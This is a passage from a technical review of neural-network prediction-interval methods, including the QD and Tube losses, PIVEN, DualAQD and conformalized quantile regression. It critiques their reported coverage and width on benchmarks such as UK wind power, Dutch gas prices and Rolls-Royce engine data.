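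### An ensemble for model uncertainty

The ten points all have an input of 1, but a network trained on them would still give an upper bound of 1.8 for an input of 2, where it has no data. Pearce and colleagues therefore train several networks from different random starting weights and treat the variation between their bounds as model uncertainty. The final upper bound is the average of the networks' upper bounds plus 1.96 times their standard deviation. The final lower bound is the average of the lower bounds minus 1.96 times their standard deviation.

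For example, five networks might put the town's upper bound at 558, 559, 560, 561 and 562 MW on an ordinary day. The average is 560 MW and the standard deviation is 1.6 MW, so the final bound is 563 MW. In a heatwave unlike anything in the training data, the five bounds might be 540, 555, 585, 600 and 620 MW, which gives a final bound of 644 MW.

In a synthetic test, Pearce and colleagues trained ten networks on inputs from −4 to −1 and from 1 to 4. The networks disagreed most in the gap between the two ranges and beyond ±4, as they should where there is no training data. Networks trained on the same data from different starting weights did better than networks trained on random resamples.

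The formula makes the interval too wide if each network's interval already accounts correctly for data noise. The variances of independent errors add, as Pearce and colleagues state, but the formula adds the standard deviations. If the standard deviation of model uncertainty is a fifth of that of the noise, the correct margin is 1.96 × √(1 + 0.2²) = 2.00 noise standard deviations. The formula gives 1.96 × 1.2 = 2.35, which would cover 97.9% of outcomes. In practice, the extra width compensates for individual networks whose intervals cover too few outcomes.

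### The benchmark on ten datasets

Pearce and colleagues compared ensembles of five QD networks with ensembles of five mean-variance networks, which assume normally distributed noise. The target coverage was 95%. The ten datasets, which include house prices, concrete strength and wine ratings, aren't time series. For most of them, they repeated the test on 20 random splits into training and test data.

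| Dataset | Coverage, normal-noise ensemble | Coverage, QD ensemble | Width of QD intervals relative to normal-noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 89% | 92% | +33% |
| Concrete | 92% | 94% | +9% |
| Energy | 99% | 97% | −7% |
| Kin8nm | 97% | 96% | +10% |
| Naval | 99% | 98% | −10% |
| Power plant | 96% | 95% | −6% |
| Protein | 96% | 95% | −15% |
| Wine | 90% | 92% | −7% |
| Yacht | 98% | 96% | −43% |
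| Song year | 96% | 96% | −15% |

The paper reports that QD intervals were 11.6% narrower on average. That average excludes the Boston and concrete datasets, where the QD intervals were wider but covered more outcomes. Over all ten datasets, the average reduction is about 5%. Without the yacht dataset, which has only 308 cases, the 11.6% figure falls to 7%.

Part of the reduction comes from lower coverage. If errors are normal, lowering coverage from 99% to 97% narrows intervals by 16%, which is more than the 7% reduction on the energy data. The protein, wine and song-year results are more convincing because the intervals were 7% to 15% narrower with about the same or higher coverage. On Boston and wine, the QD ensemble covered only 92% of outcomes, three points below the target even with the added margin.

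The QD networks were harder to train than the mean-variance networks. They needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps), were more sensitive to how quickly the steps shrank, and took two to ten times as many passes through the data. The noisy slope of the smoothed count probably contributed to these difficulties.

An appendix compares single networks trained on the QD loss and on a smoothed LUBE loss, using 200 synthetic training points. With normal noise, gradient descent gave 91% coverage and a mean width of 0.97 for QD, and 90% and 1.16 for LUBE. With exponential noise, both gave 91% coverage, with mean widths of 0.84 for QD and 0.80 for LUBE. Pearce and colleagues call the results comparable and say they didn't expect QD to affect performance much. The main advantages of QD are that it suits gradient descent and has no zero-width solution.

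### Adding a point forecast

A QD network outputs no point forecast, and the captured width excludes every case the interval misses. *Prediction Intervals: Split Normal Mixture from Quality-Driven Deep Ensembles* (Salem, Langseth and Ramampiaro, 2020) addresses the first problem with QD+, which gives the network a third output for the point forecast. The loss adds the squared error of that forecast and a penalty when it falls outside the interval. To combine networks, Salem et al. treat each one's output as a split normal distribution, a bell curve with a different spread on each side, and average the distributions.

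Their appendix also gives results for single networks, before they combined them. On the same ten datasets, QD networks covered 91.5% of outcomes on average and QD+ networks 89.7%, with QD+ covering only 76% on the yacht dataset. In the tests by Pearce and colleagues, QD ensembles averaged 95.1%, so much of the coverage seems to come from the margin for disagreement between networks.

*PIVEN* (2020), whose method is also known as IPIV, computes the point forecast from the bounds. The network outputs the bounds L and U and a number v between 0 and 1, and the forecast is vU + (1 − v)L. If the bounds are 500 and 560 MW and v is 0.4, the forecast is 524 MW. The forecast always lies within the interval, so the loss needs no penalty to keep it there. The loss includes the forecast's squared error for every case, which pulls the bounds towards outcomes outside the interval, where the captured width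 doesn't apply.

On the Boston, concrete, energy, kin8nm and naval data, the intervals in *PIVEN* were 5% to 11% narrower than QD intervals, with almost identical coverage. QD+ intervals covered 99% to 100% of observations in the same test but were up to ten times as wide as QD's. When its own authors tested QD+, single networks covered too little, so the results depend heavily on how researchers tune the method.

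Morales and Sheppard (2022), in *Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation*, object that one network has to trade the accuracy of its point forecast against the quality of its interval. Their method, DualAQD, trains one network for the point forecast and then a second for the bounds. The second network's loss counts an outcome as covered only if the interval contains both the outcome and the first network's forecast. DualAQD also adjusts the balance between width and coverage automatically during training, replacing the hand-tuned λ. To measure model uncertainty, it runs a single network repeatedly with random variations instead of training an ensemble.

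Before each pass through the data, DualAQD sorts the training examples by interval width, so each batch contains intervals of similar width. Morales and Sheppard do this to avoid unnecessarily wide intervals. Doing the same with the QD loss should also make the model less likely to shift its misses to volatile periods, because a batch of volatile cases would have to reach the target coverage by itself.

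### Several horizons

*DeepPIPE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a method designed for time series that makes no assumption about the distribution and handles several forecast horizons.

Extending the QD penalty to several horizons requires care in choosing n. A batch of 100 daily forecasts, each covering 24 hours, contains 2,400 outcomes. Setting n = 2,400 treats these outcomes as independent and makes the penalty 24 times as large as setting n = 100. But if all the misses fall on the same days, the batch contains only 100 independent observations. A developer can avoid this by calculating a separate penalty for each horizon, with n = 100.

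### Relaxed quantile regression

Like the interval score, some later losses penalise each forecast separately and so need no count. Pouplin, Jeffares and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Quantile Regression*, multiply the outcome's distances from the two bounds. The product (y − L)(y − U) is positive outside the interval and negative inside it. Their loss is

- (1 − α)(y − L)(y − U) if y is outside
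- −α(y − L)(y − U) if y is inside.

At the minimum, the slopes with respect to both bounds are zero. This requires that the interval cover 1 − α of outcomes and that the covered outcomes have the same mean as all outcomes. If the distribution is symmetric, the equal-tailed interval meets both conditions.

With skewed noise, the second condition can make the intervals very wide. For the power cuts, which last one hour on average, the interval from 0.08 to 3.93 hours minimizes the loss. It is 31% wider than the equal-tailed interval because it has to include enough long cuts to keep the mean of the cuts inside it at one hour.

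Pouplin and colleagues therefore also offer a version that penalizes width. With a 90% target, this version covered 89.3% of outcomes on kin8nm with a mean width of 0.42, while quantile regression covered 91.9% with a mean width of 0.50. If the errors were normal, the lower coverage would account for about half of the 16% reduction in width. On Miami house prices, the two methods had equal widths, but quantile regression covered 90.5% of outcomes and the penalized version 88.9%.

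Multiplying the two distances also makes the loss sensitive to outliers. In *Tube Loss*, Anand, Bandyopadhyay and Chandra (2026) added 60 extreme outcomes to 3,000 ordinary ones, and the bounds from relaxed quantile regression crossed.

### The Tube loss

Anand and colleagues proposed a loss that grows in proportion to distance, like the pinball loss. It divides the interval at the point m = rU + (1 − r)L, where the forecaster chooses r between 0 and 1. At r = 0.5, m is the midpoint. The loss has four cases:

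- (1 − α)(y − U) if y is above U
- α(U − y) if y is between m and U
- α(y − L) if y is between L and m
- (1 − α)(L − y) if y is below L.

For a 90% interval from 500 to 560 MW with r = 0.5, an outcome of 570 MW gives a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and an outcome of 550 MW gives 0.1 × 10 = 1. Gradient descent moves the nearer bound inwards when an outcome is covered and outwards when it is missed, and the gradient for a missed outcome is nine times as large.

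The coverage follows from balancing these forces. Raising U by a small amount d reduces the loss by (1 − α)d for each outcome above U and increases it by αd for each outcome between m and U. At the minimum the two effects cancel, so

(1 − α)P(y > U) = αP(m < y < U).

A share α of the outcomes above m lies above U and, by the same argument for L, a share α of the outcomes below m lies below L. The interval therefore misses a share α of all outcomes, wherever m lies. Anand and colleagues prove this for large samples.

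A smaller r puts m closer to the lower bound and moves the interval down, which narrows it when the long tail is on the right. Anand and colleagues say that r = 0.5 leaves α/2 of outcomes on each side, but that requires a symmetric distribution, because the midpoint isn't the median when the noise is skewed. For the power cuts, the conditions at r = 0.5 give an interval from 0.10 to 4.70 hours, with 9.1% of outcomes below it and 0.9% above. This interval is 56% wider than the equal-tailed one.

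Their own test supports this. With skewed noise from a chi-squared distribution and an 80% coverage target, r = 0.5 gave a mean width of 6.47, while the equal-tailed interval for that distribution is 5.67 wide. Lowering r to 0.1 reduced the width by 21.8% and left coverage almost unchanged.

### The missing boundary term

The proof is sound for r = 0.5, but it is incomplete for other values because moving either bound also moves m, so some outcomes switch from one side of m to the other. The loss is α(1 − r)(U − L) just above m and αr(U − L) just below it. These are equal when r is 0.5. When r is 0.1, the loss drops by eight ninths as an outcome passes from above m to below it, which shifts the minimum toward higher bounds.

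Anand and colleagues move the bounds by so little that no outcome in the sample crosses m, and they treat an outcome exactly at m as negligible in a large sample. But the gaps between outcomes shrink as the sample grows, so the permitted movement shrinks too. For any fixed small movement, the number of outcomes that cross m grows in proportion to n, just like the other terms. If f(m) is the density at m, including the crossings gives a miss rate at the true minimum of

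α[1 + (2r − 1)²(U − L)f(m)].

The extra term is zero only at r = 0.5 or when no outcomes fall near m. The table shows its effect for 90% intervals on the power cuts. Its second and third columns describe the interval that meets the conditions in the proof.

| r | Interval in the proof (hours) | Width | Its coverage | Coverage at the true minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 to 4.70 | 4.61 | 90% | 90% |
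| 0.3 | 0.07 to 3.36 | 3.29 | 90% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 to 2.58 | 2.56 | 90% | 79% |

Gradient descent still moves toward the intervals with 90% coverage. The software calculates the slope for each outcome within its own case, so the jump at m has no effect on it. That explains why the jump caused no trouble in Anand and colleagues' experiments, and why changing r barely affected their coverage. The coverage result therefore describes where training settles, not the minimum of the loss. Using a swarm search, or keeping the network with the lowest Tube loss on held-out data, would favour intervals that cover too little.

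Anand and colleagues also allow a penalty of δ times the width when coverage on held-out data exceeds the target. With this penalty, the gradients balance at a miss rate of α + 2δ instead of α, so with δ = 0.01, a 95% target becomes 93%. On a dataset of 167 cases, they increased δ until held-out coverage fell from 82% to 80%, which cut the width by 44%. But they measured the width on only about 17 test cases, and if the errors were normal, that drop in coverage would narrow the intervals by about 4%.

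Unlike the QD loss, the Tube loss doesn't reward a sufficiently flexible network for moving misses between calm and volatile periods, because the forces on the bounds have to balance separately under each set of conditions. However, Anand and colleagues prove only that average coverage approaches the target as the amount of data grows without limit, and they note that this doesn't guarantee the right coverage under each set of conditions.

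### Forecasting with the Tube loss

Anand and colleagues tested the loss on six time series with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They trained on the first 70% of each series and tested on the rest, with a target coverage of 95%. They compared the results with those from a pair of LSTMs trained on the pinball loss, one for each quantile, and an LSTM trained on QD+. They set r to 0.5 for every series except beer production (0.1), and δ to 0.01 for every series except sunspots.

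| Series | Coverage: quantiles | Coverage: Tube | Coverage: QD+ | Width: quantiles | Width: Tube | Width: QD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity production | 95% | 95% | 96% | 18.23 | 17.02 | 54.63 |
| Sunspots | 93% | 95% | 43% | 121.09 | 113.98 | 24.06 |
| Wave height | 96% | 96% | 96% | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Temperature | 95% | 94% | 79% | 24.82 | 15.56 | 5.94 |
| Daily births | 95% | 96% | 94% | 28.20 | 28.09 | 38.98 |
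| Beer production | 94% | 95% | 96% | 134.8 | 42.91 | 159.71 |

The Tube intervals were narrower than the quantile intervals on all six series, by 0.4% to 68%. The three shortest series have about 110 to 140 test cases each, so their coverage has a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points. The paper gives no standard errors for any of the six. A 68% reduction at similar coverage is hard to attribute to the loss alone, since both methods should find nearly the same interval when the noise is roughly symmetric. It is more likely that the quantile networks for beer production fit the data poorly.

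The Tube networks also trained in 33% to 63% less time, because the quantile regression they were compared with used two networks. Quantile regression doesn't require two, since one network can output both quantiles and train on the sum of their pinball losses.

A larger test used 26,304 hourly wind speeds from San Francisco and three kinds of network: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler recurrent network) and a TCN, which applies the same filters along the whole series. For the same kind of network, Tube intervals were 2% to 14% narrower than quantile intervals. The GRU results are the easiest to compare because both versions covered 95.1% of the observed values. The mean width was 4.86 for the Tube version and 4.96 for the quantile version.

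The ranking of methods in that test shows the drawback of a strict coverage target. Anand and colleagues rank every method with coverage below 95% after all those that reach it. A mixture density network, which outputs a blend of normal distributions, ranked tenth of 12 because it covered 94.9%, although its interval width of 4.62 was almost the same as that of the second-placed method. With about 7,900 test hours, the margin of error for coverage is at least half a percentage point, so the network's result is consistent with 95%.

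One of the paper's synthetic results can't hold for new data. The noise was uniform between −1 and 1, so an interval of width w covers at most w/2 of outcomes. The paper reports 95% coverage for Tube intervals with a mean width of 1.78, which could cover at most 89%. In this comparison, the Tube loss's apparent advantage over QD, whose intervals were 2.17 wide and covered 98%, is therefore unreliable.

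Anand and colleagues also found that results with the QD loss depended heavily on s, and that training deep forecasting networks with it often produced undefined values. One possible cause is that the captured width becomes zero divided by zero when a batch contains no covered outcomes.

### Letting the network abstain

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, trained networks to withhold a forecast when it is likely to be bad. Their method, SelPI, adds two gates to the outputs used in *PIVEN*. One learns when the interval is likely to miss the true value, and the other learns when the point forecast is likely to be in the wrong part of the interval. The network issues a forecast only if both gates accept the case. The loss weights each case by its gate's output and adds a penalty if the gates accept too few cases, since the network could otherwise lower its loss by rejecting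 almost all of them.

A simpler rule would be to abstain when the interval is wide. Rubi and Katz tested how well width predicts misses on 18 datasets, none of them set up as a forecasting problem. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen miss has a wider interval than a randomly chosen covered case, where 50% means width gives no information. The median was 38%, so narrow intervals missed more often than wide ones. The gate trained to predict misses scored 79% on the same measure.

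This is the opposite of the pattern in the two-regime example, where misses shift to volatile periods and the figure would be 67%. On these datasets, overconfidence in cases that seemed easy apparently outweighed the QD loss's incentive to let wide intervals miss. Disagreement within an ensemble of five networks scored only 58% to 59%, which suggests the ensemble margin often widens the wrong intervals.

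The target coverage was 95%. When the networks gave intervals for about 70% of cases, the intervals accepted by the gates had a median coverage of 94.6%, compared with 88.7% when the same networks abstained on the widest intervals instead. The intervals accepted by the gates were typically 9% wider, but they had a better interval score on all 18 datasets because they missed the true value far less often.

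Rubi and Katz give no coverage guarantee for the accepted cases. A grid operator also can't abstain from buying reserves for a difficult hour. The operator could use the gates to decide when to switch to a more cautious method, but would then have to check each method's coverage in the hours when that method is used.

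## How well directly trained intervals cover in tests

A network's intervals can cover 95% of outcomes in training but fewer once it is in use. Most benchmarks for the QD and Tube losses used datasets that aren't time series, so they are weak evidence about coverage of later observations. Tests on electricity, gas prices and wind speed are more relevant, though few include both a directly trained network and a good conventional forecast.

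### Correct average coverage, but not for every network

Kabir and colleagues compared their own loss with four existing ones on wind generation and electricity demand in the UK, using data from August 2012 to August 2019. The networks forecast five minutes ahead. The researchers trained 500 networks by annealing for each combination of existing loss, series and nominal coverage, and 1,000 for their own loss. The table gives the results for wind power at a target of 95%, with widths and misses as percentages of the data's range.

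| Loss | Average coverage | Standard deviation between networks (points) | Mean width | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBE | 95.1% | 1.4 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Wan's (interval score and coverage error) | 95.1% | 0.3 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| Marín's (distance from the midpoint) | 95.2% | 1.4 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| Zhang's (total miss distance) | 94.2% | 3.4 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Kabir's | 95.1% | 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

The 500 LUBE networks had the right coverage on average, but a forecaster normally uses only one. If coverage is normally distributed across networks, about one network in 15 would cover less than 93% of outcomes at a target of 95%, and so have at least 40% more misses than intended. Coverage varied more at a target of 90%, where the standard deviation was 2.6 points and about one network in 20 would cover less than 86%. Demand was easier to predict, and the standard deviation at 95% was only 0.7 points.

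Most of this 1.4-point variation probably comes from differences between the networks, which started from different random weights, and little from chance in the test data. Seven years of five-minute data contain over 700,000 values. If misses were independent, testing on only 1% of those values would give PICP a standard error of about 0.25 points.

The published figures also leave out failed networks, because Kabir and colleagues counted only those with plausible intervals. This excluded about 13% of the LUBE runs, but about 1% of those with Wan's loss and 0.2% of those with their own, so the exclusions improve LUBE's reported results the most. A forecaster can discard bad networks too, but only if the fault is visible before the network is used. Intervals of zero width are easy to spot, but a network that will cover 92% of outcomes instead of 95% looks much like a good one.

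Wan's loss reduced the standard deviation of coverage from 1.4 points to 0.3. Its intervals were 43% wider than LUBE's, and its misses were about a third as large. The steadier coverage may come more from the coverage error in this loss than from the interval score. In the version that Kabir and colleagues tested, with the series scaled to a range of one, the interval score adds about 0.009 to the loss for wind power at 95%. One percentage point of coverage error adds 0.01, so minimizing the loss strongly favors correcting average coverage first.

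Steadier coverage didn't always come with a better trade-off between width and misses. A rough interval score for each loss, where lower is better, is the mean width plus 2/α times the product of the average miss rate and the average miss distance. On wind power at 95%, LUBE scores slightly better than Wan's loss, about 7.8 to 8.5. At 90% LUBE scores worse, 8.7 to 7.6, and at 80% the gap is much larger, 8.7 to 5.5.

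### A safety margin for coverage

The loss proposed by Kabir and colleagues includes a small safety margin, so training for 95% intervals targets 95.1% coverage. These networks averaged 95.09% on the test data. About 85% of all networks trained with this loss exceeded their nominal coverage, compared with fewer than 70% of those trained with the other losses.

Such a small margin is useful only because coverage varied little between these networks. One percentage point of coverage error adds 0.1 to the loss, more than the mean width of 0.074, so training keeps coverage close to the target. With the original LUBE loss, a forecaster who wanted 95% of networks to reach the target would need a margin of about 2.3 percentage points. If the errors were normal, that would widen the intervals by about 13%.

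The new loss also shortened training. On wind power at 95%, the typical network came within one point of its target after 45 iterations, compared with 91 for LUBE. But the new loss produced intervals 37% wider than LUBE's at the same average coverage, so users who care only about mean width would still prefer LUBE.

The comparison covers five losses from the same family but no ordinary quantile regression or intervals built from past errors, so it can't show whether direct training was worthwhile. The setting was also favourable, with a long record, a very short horizon and a national grid that rarely changes much in five minutes.

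### Gas prices before and after a shock

European gas prices are a much harder test. Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann's *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks* (2024) compared statistical models with neural networks on 3,123 daily prices from the Dutch trading hub, from September 2010 to January 2023. The standard deviation of daily price changes was €0.45 per megawatt-hour before July 2021 and €11.54 afterwards. If both sets of changes were normally distributed, a fixed interval covering 90% of the earlier changes would have covered only about 5% of the later ones.

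The researchers kept the data in time order and retrained the networks every ten days. They tested 90% intervals for the next day's price over two periods: 165 days from June 2021 to January 2022, when volatility was rising, and 60 days from October 2022 to January 2023, when the market was calming down. Neither period includes the price peak in the summer of 2022.

One of the two statistical models, ARMA-APARCH, is an autoregression whose intervals widen after large errors. The other uses a copula, a formula for how today's price depends on yesterday's, chosen to allow for extreme values. The networks were a plain feedforward network, a TCN and an LSTM. The feedforward network and the TCN each had one version trained on the pinball loss and one on the QD loss.

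| Model | Coverage, shock | Width, shock | Interval score, shock | Coverage, after | Width, after | Interval score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA-APARCH | 84% | 14.8 | 27.0 | 88% | 27.1 | 42.3 |
| Copula | 58% | 10.7 | 36.7 | 83% | 25.1 | 38.6 |
| Feedforward, quantiles | 84% | 19.1 | 33.4 | 89% | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Feedforward, QD | 91% | 22.1 | 30.3 | 98% | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| TCN, quantiles | 63% | 11.6 | 40.2 | 90% | 35.0 | 51.3 |
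| TCN, QD | 88% | 27.8 | 49.4 | 86% | 37.6 | 52.4 |
| LSTM, quantiles | 27% | 15.8 | 262.6 | 90% | 36.2 | 48.2 |

During the shock, only the feedforward QD network reached 90% coverage. Schlueter and colleagues rank it first for that period because coverage is their main criterion. ARMA-APARCH's intervals missed 27 outcomes instead of the expected 16 or 17, so it failed Christoffersen's rate test. Its interval score was still 11% better than the QD network's because its intervals were a third narrower.

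The QD network may have succeeded in the shock without adapting well to it, because intervals that were too wide for a calm market became about right when volatility jumped. With small training batches, the QD loss is lowest when coverage is above the target, and the batches here had at most 64 cases. The later results fit this explanation, as coverage rose to 98% and the intervals were more than twice as wide as those of ARMA-APARCH. However, the TCN trained on the same loss fell to 86% coverage in that period, so the pattern isn't consistent.

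The fairest test of direct training compares the two losses on the same kind of network. In the shock, QD's wider intervals raised coverage from 84% to 91% for the feedforward network and from 63% to 88% for the TCN. But QD had a better interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, in only one of the four comparisons, the feedforward network in the shock.

Most models' intervals were too narrow during the shock because the models had been trained mainly on data from a calm market. Schlueter and colleagues found that many intervals were too wide after the shock because the training data then included it. Retraining every ten days does little to fix this if each new training set still contains a decade of old prices. Dropping the old prices leaves a large network with too few examples, whereas ARMA-APARCH has few coefficients and responds directly to recent errors.

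The LSTM's 27% coverage shows how badly a network can fail outside the range of its training data. Nearly all of its loss came from prices above the upper bound. When the researchers added a rough copy of the later price peak to its training data, it performed about as well as the other networks. This suggests that the missing price range caused much of the failure, although no forecaster could have added the peak at the time.

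The test periods are so short that, even with independent misses, the margin of error for 90% coverage is ±4.6 points over 165 days and ±7.6 over 60. After the shock, every model except the feedforward QD network had coverage consistent with 90%, including the copula at 83%. The QD network's unrounded result, 90.73% of 165 days, isn't a whole number of days, so the networks' figures are probably averages over several training runs, and a single run could have done better or worse.

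### Wind speed and the rule that every test must reach 95%

*Tube Loss based Deep Networks For Improving the Probabilistic Forecasting of Wind Speed* (2025) compares the Tube loss, the QD loss and the pinball loss used in quantile regression on LSTMs, GRUs and TCNs. It reports that the Tube networks reached the 95% coverage target in every case. The QD loss fell short once, with an LSTM in Los Angeles. Quantile regression fell short twice, with TCNs in Los Angeles and San Francisco, and sometimes covered far more than 95%. In two of the paper's average comparisons, the Tube intervals were 10% and 27% narrower than the quantile intervals.

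If a network's true coverage is exactly 95%, its measured coverage falls below 95% in roughly half of all tests, so a correctly calibrated network should not reach the target every time. Three kinds of network in two cities make at least six tests. If the tests were independent and true coverage were exactly 95%, the chance of all six reaching the target would be about 1 in 64. The Tube networks therefore probably had true coverage slightly above 95%, or shared a lucky test period. Either would be acceptable to many users, but a rule that counts every result below 95% as a failure favours methods that cover too much.

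These results also overlap with later evidence for the Tube loss, so the three publications in favour of the method are not three independent tests. Anand and colleagues tested the loss on San Francisco wind speeds with the same three kinds of network, and the survey by Besher and colleagues bases its favourable account on those experiments.

### Jet engines and the choice of target

*Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation* (Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested five interval methods on data from Rolls-Royce engines. The networks estimated the gas temperature in the turbine from three shaft speeds and two pressures measured at the same moment. The researchers trained and tuned the networks on 122 engines and tested them on six others. The test therefore measures how well the intervals transfer to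 new engines, not how well they forecast later temperatures.

| Method | Coverage (target 95%) | Mean width (°C) | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance estimation | 96% | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| LUBE | 98% | 39.7 | 39.7 |
| Constant width from past errors | 94% | 32.2 | 86.9 |
| Bayesian (random dropout) | 96% | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 35% | 6.8 | 7.8 × 10¹³ |

The LUBE intervals were the most reliable, with 98% coverage. Instead of the CWC, Barry-Straume and colleagues minimised the mean width plus 75 times the average distance by which outcomes missed their intervals. This is the interval score with 2/α = 75, so α is 2.7% and the loss is lowest for a 97.3% equal-tailed interval. The 98% coverage is close to what that loss should produce. A multiplier of 40 would have matched the 95% target.

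The higher target also explains why LUBE's intervals looked wider than those from mean-variance estimation. If the errors are normal, rescaling each method's intervals to 95% coverage gives widths of roughly 33°C for LUBE, 35°C for mean-variance estimation and 34°C for the constant-width method. Those differences are too small to rank the three methods on six engines. The CWC separates them much more because the constant-width method's coverage falls one point short, which multiplies its CWC by 2.7.

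The ensemble's intervals had 35% coverage and were 6.8°C wide. Its point forecasts had an average error of 6.1°C and a root mean square error of about 7.4°C, so a 95% interval that allowed for data noise would be about 29°C wide. This gap suggests that the reported intervals included only the disagreement between the networks. The bootstrap method that Heskes described adds an estimate of the data noise, so the 35% coverage isn't evidence against ensembles in general.

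### Quantile networks before and after correction

In the widest comparison, Dewolf and colleagues tested Bayesian, ensemble, direct and conformal methods on ten datasets with a target coverage of 90%. They describe LUBE and QD but didn't run either. Their direct method was a network that outputs two quantiles. They also tested a version corrected by conformal prediction, which used half the training data to measure the errors of the bounds and then moved both bounds outwards or inwards by a fixed amount.

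The table shows averages over 50 random splits.

| Dataset | Coverage before correction | Coverage after correction | Change in mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 91.4% | 89.9% | +9% |
| Naval engines | 99.7% | 90.0% | −30% |
| Power plant | 91.9% | 90.0% | −6% |
| Robot arm | 90.8% | 89.9% | +26% |
| Residential buildings | 95.0% | 90.4% | +24% |
| Crime | 85.7% | 90.4% | +9% |
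| Facebook comments | 91.6% | 90.2% | −28% |
| Blog feedback | 89.8% | 90.0% | −17% |
| São Paulo traffic | 80.7% | 90.0% | +42% |
| School results | 83.8% | 90.4% | +17% |

Before correction, average coverage ranged from 81% to 99.7%, so a consistent loss did not by itself give calibrated intervals. But these figures don't isolate the effect of the pinball loss. The researchers used coverage and width to decide when to stop training, and the set-up includes a softening factor that makes the network estimate the 10% and 90% quantiles, which bound an 80% interval. If the uncorrected networks used this factor, their target coverage was in effect a mixture of 80% and 90%.

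The correction brought average coverage close to 90% on every dataset. On seven of the ten, it also made coverage more consistent across splits. On the Facebook and blog data, the standard deviation fell from 4.1 points to 0.4.

A drawback of reserving data for the correction is that less is left to train the network. On the robot-arm data, coverage was 90.8% before the correction, yet the corrected intervals were 26% wider. On the residential data, the corrected intervals were 24% wider but covered fewer outcomes. When Dewolf and colleagues used three quarters of the data for training instead of half, the intervals narrowed by 7% on average and coverage did not change significantly.

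Using the same data for both training and correction made coverage fall sharply for some models. A network's errors are smaller on data it has already fitted than on new data, so a correction based on them is too small.

### Why coverage falls short

That last experiment is the clearest example of overfitted coverage. Losses with a coverage penalty are especially prone to this problem, and it was probably present in a milder form when the coverage of some LUBE networks fell slightly short on the UK test data.

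Selecting among networks can produce the same gap. Suppose four networks each have a true coverage of 94%, and a forecaster checks them on 500 independent cases. Each has about a 20% chance of appearing to cover at least 95%. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 59%. The actual chance is lower because the networks are tested on the same cases. Any network that passes still covers only 94% of later outcomes.

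Choosing the best run on the test data makes published coverage look better than it is. With LUBE's standard deviation of 1.4 points, a typical network's coverage is about 1.1 points from the average. If a developer trains ten networks and reports the one closest to the target, its measured coverage will usually be only about 0.2 points off. Kabir and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by reporting averages and standard deviations over hundreds of networks, which would be good practice for other developers of interval losses too.

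Small samples add error even without selection. The São Paulo traffic data contain only 135 cases, split into 54 for training, 54 for the correction and 27 for the test. The corrected intervals' true coverage should have a standard deviation of about 4 points across splits, and PICP on 27 test cases has a standard error of 5.8 points. Together these give a standard deviation of about 7 points, close to the 7.7 that Dewolf and colleagues observed. A forecaster with one short calibration period can't tell whether the interval covers 86% of outcomes or 94%.

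Random splits can hide the effect of drift, a gradual or sudden change in the series. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the first 80% of a record and 3 for the last 20%. A constant 90% interval trained on the first 80% covers only 42% of outcomes in the rest. Shuffling the record before splitting it puts both periods in the training data, and the interval then covers 90% of the test cases.

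Dewolf and colleagues used random splits, treated all ten datasets as static and left time series for later work. Barry-Straume and colleagues split their data by engine. Of these studies, the gas-price comparison shows the effect of drift most clearly, because its test periods came after the training data and the series changed greatly. None of the studies measured the same network's coverage under both a random and a chronological split, so it remains uncertain how much coverage differs between the two on real series.

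### Coverage in particular conditions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns average coverage. Kabir et al., Schlueter et al., Barry-Straume et al. and Dewolf et al. did not test whether directly trained forecasts keep their nominal coverage at each hour of the day or each level of recent volatility, or whether one miss makes another more likely. Dewolf et al. say that they did not consider conditional behaviour.

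The gas-price study comes closest to testing whether the models were calibrated given the information available each day, since it reports coverage separately for two periods. But the researchers defined those periods after seeing the prices, and a forecaster in June 2021 couldn't have known that a shock had begun. The results therefore show only how the models performed during a particular episode.

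The jet-engine study reports results for take-off, climb and cruise, but they can't all be for the same intervals as its overall results. LUBE's coverage is between 99.3% and 100% in the three phases but 98% overall, and its mean width is at least 41.5°C in every phase but 39.7°C overall. Both overall figures should lie between the lowest and highest phase figures. The phase results probably come from separately trained networks or different data, so they can't be used to judge whether the main LUBE intervals worked equally well throughout a flight.

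On UK wind power, the outcomes that fell outside LUBE's intervals missed them by an average of 23% of the interval width. If errors were normal with constant size, the average miss for a 95% interval would be about a tenth of its width. The larger misses could mean that the networks kept their intervals narrow during sudden changes, as Kabir and colleagues suggest, but heavy-tailed errors could also cause them, even with correct conditional coverage.

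Grouping the UK forecasts by the size of the previous hour's errors would help separate these explanations. If LUBE's coverage fell well below 95% after large errors and rose above it after small ones, the networks would be keeping their intervals narrow by missing more often in volatile periods. The data would also suit Christoffersen's tests, because the forecasts are only one step ahead and the record is long enough to contain thousands of misses. Daily cycles in volatility would make the versions that Clements and Taylor proposed more appropriate.

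## Correcting the bounds with held-out and recent errors

The intervals from a network trained on any of these losses can cover too few or too many new outcomes. Conformal prediction corrects this after training. The forecaster measures how far outcomes fell outside the network's intervals on data not used for training, then widens or narrows every new interval by an amount calculated from those errors.

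### Moving both bounds by a ranked error

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, developed the correction for a pair of bounds. Each held-out case gets the score

s = max(L − y, y − U).

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer bound, with a minus sign if the outcome is inside the interval. For an interval from 500 to 560 MW, an outcome of 565 scores 5 and an outcome of 540 scores −20.

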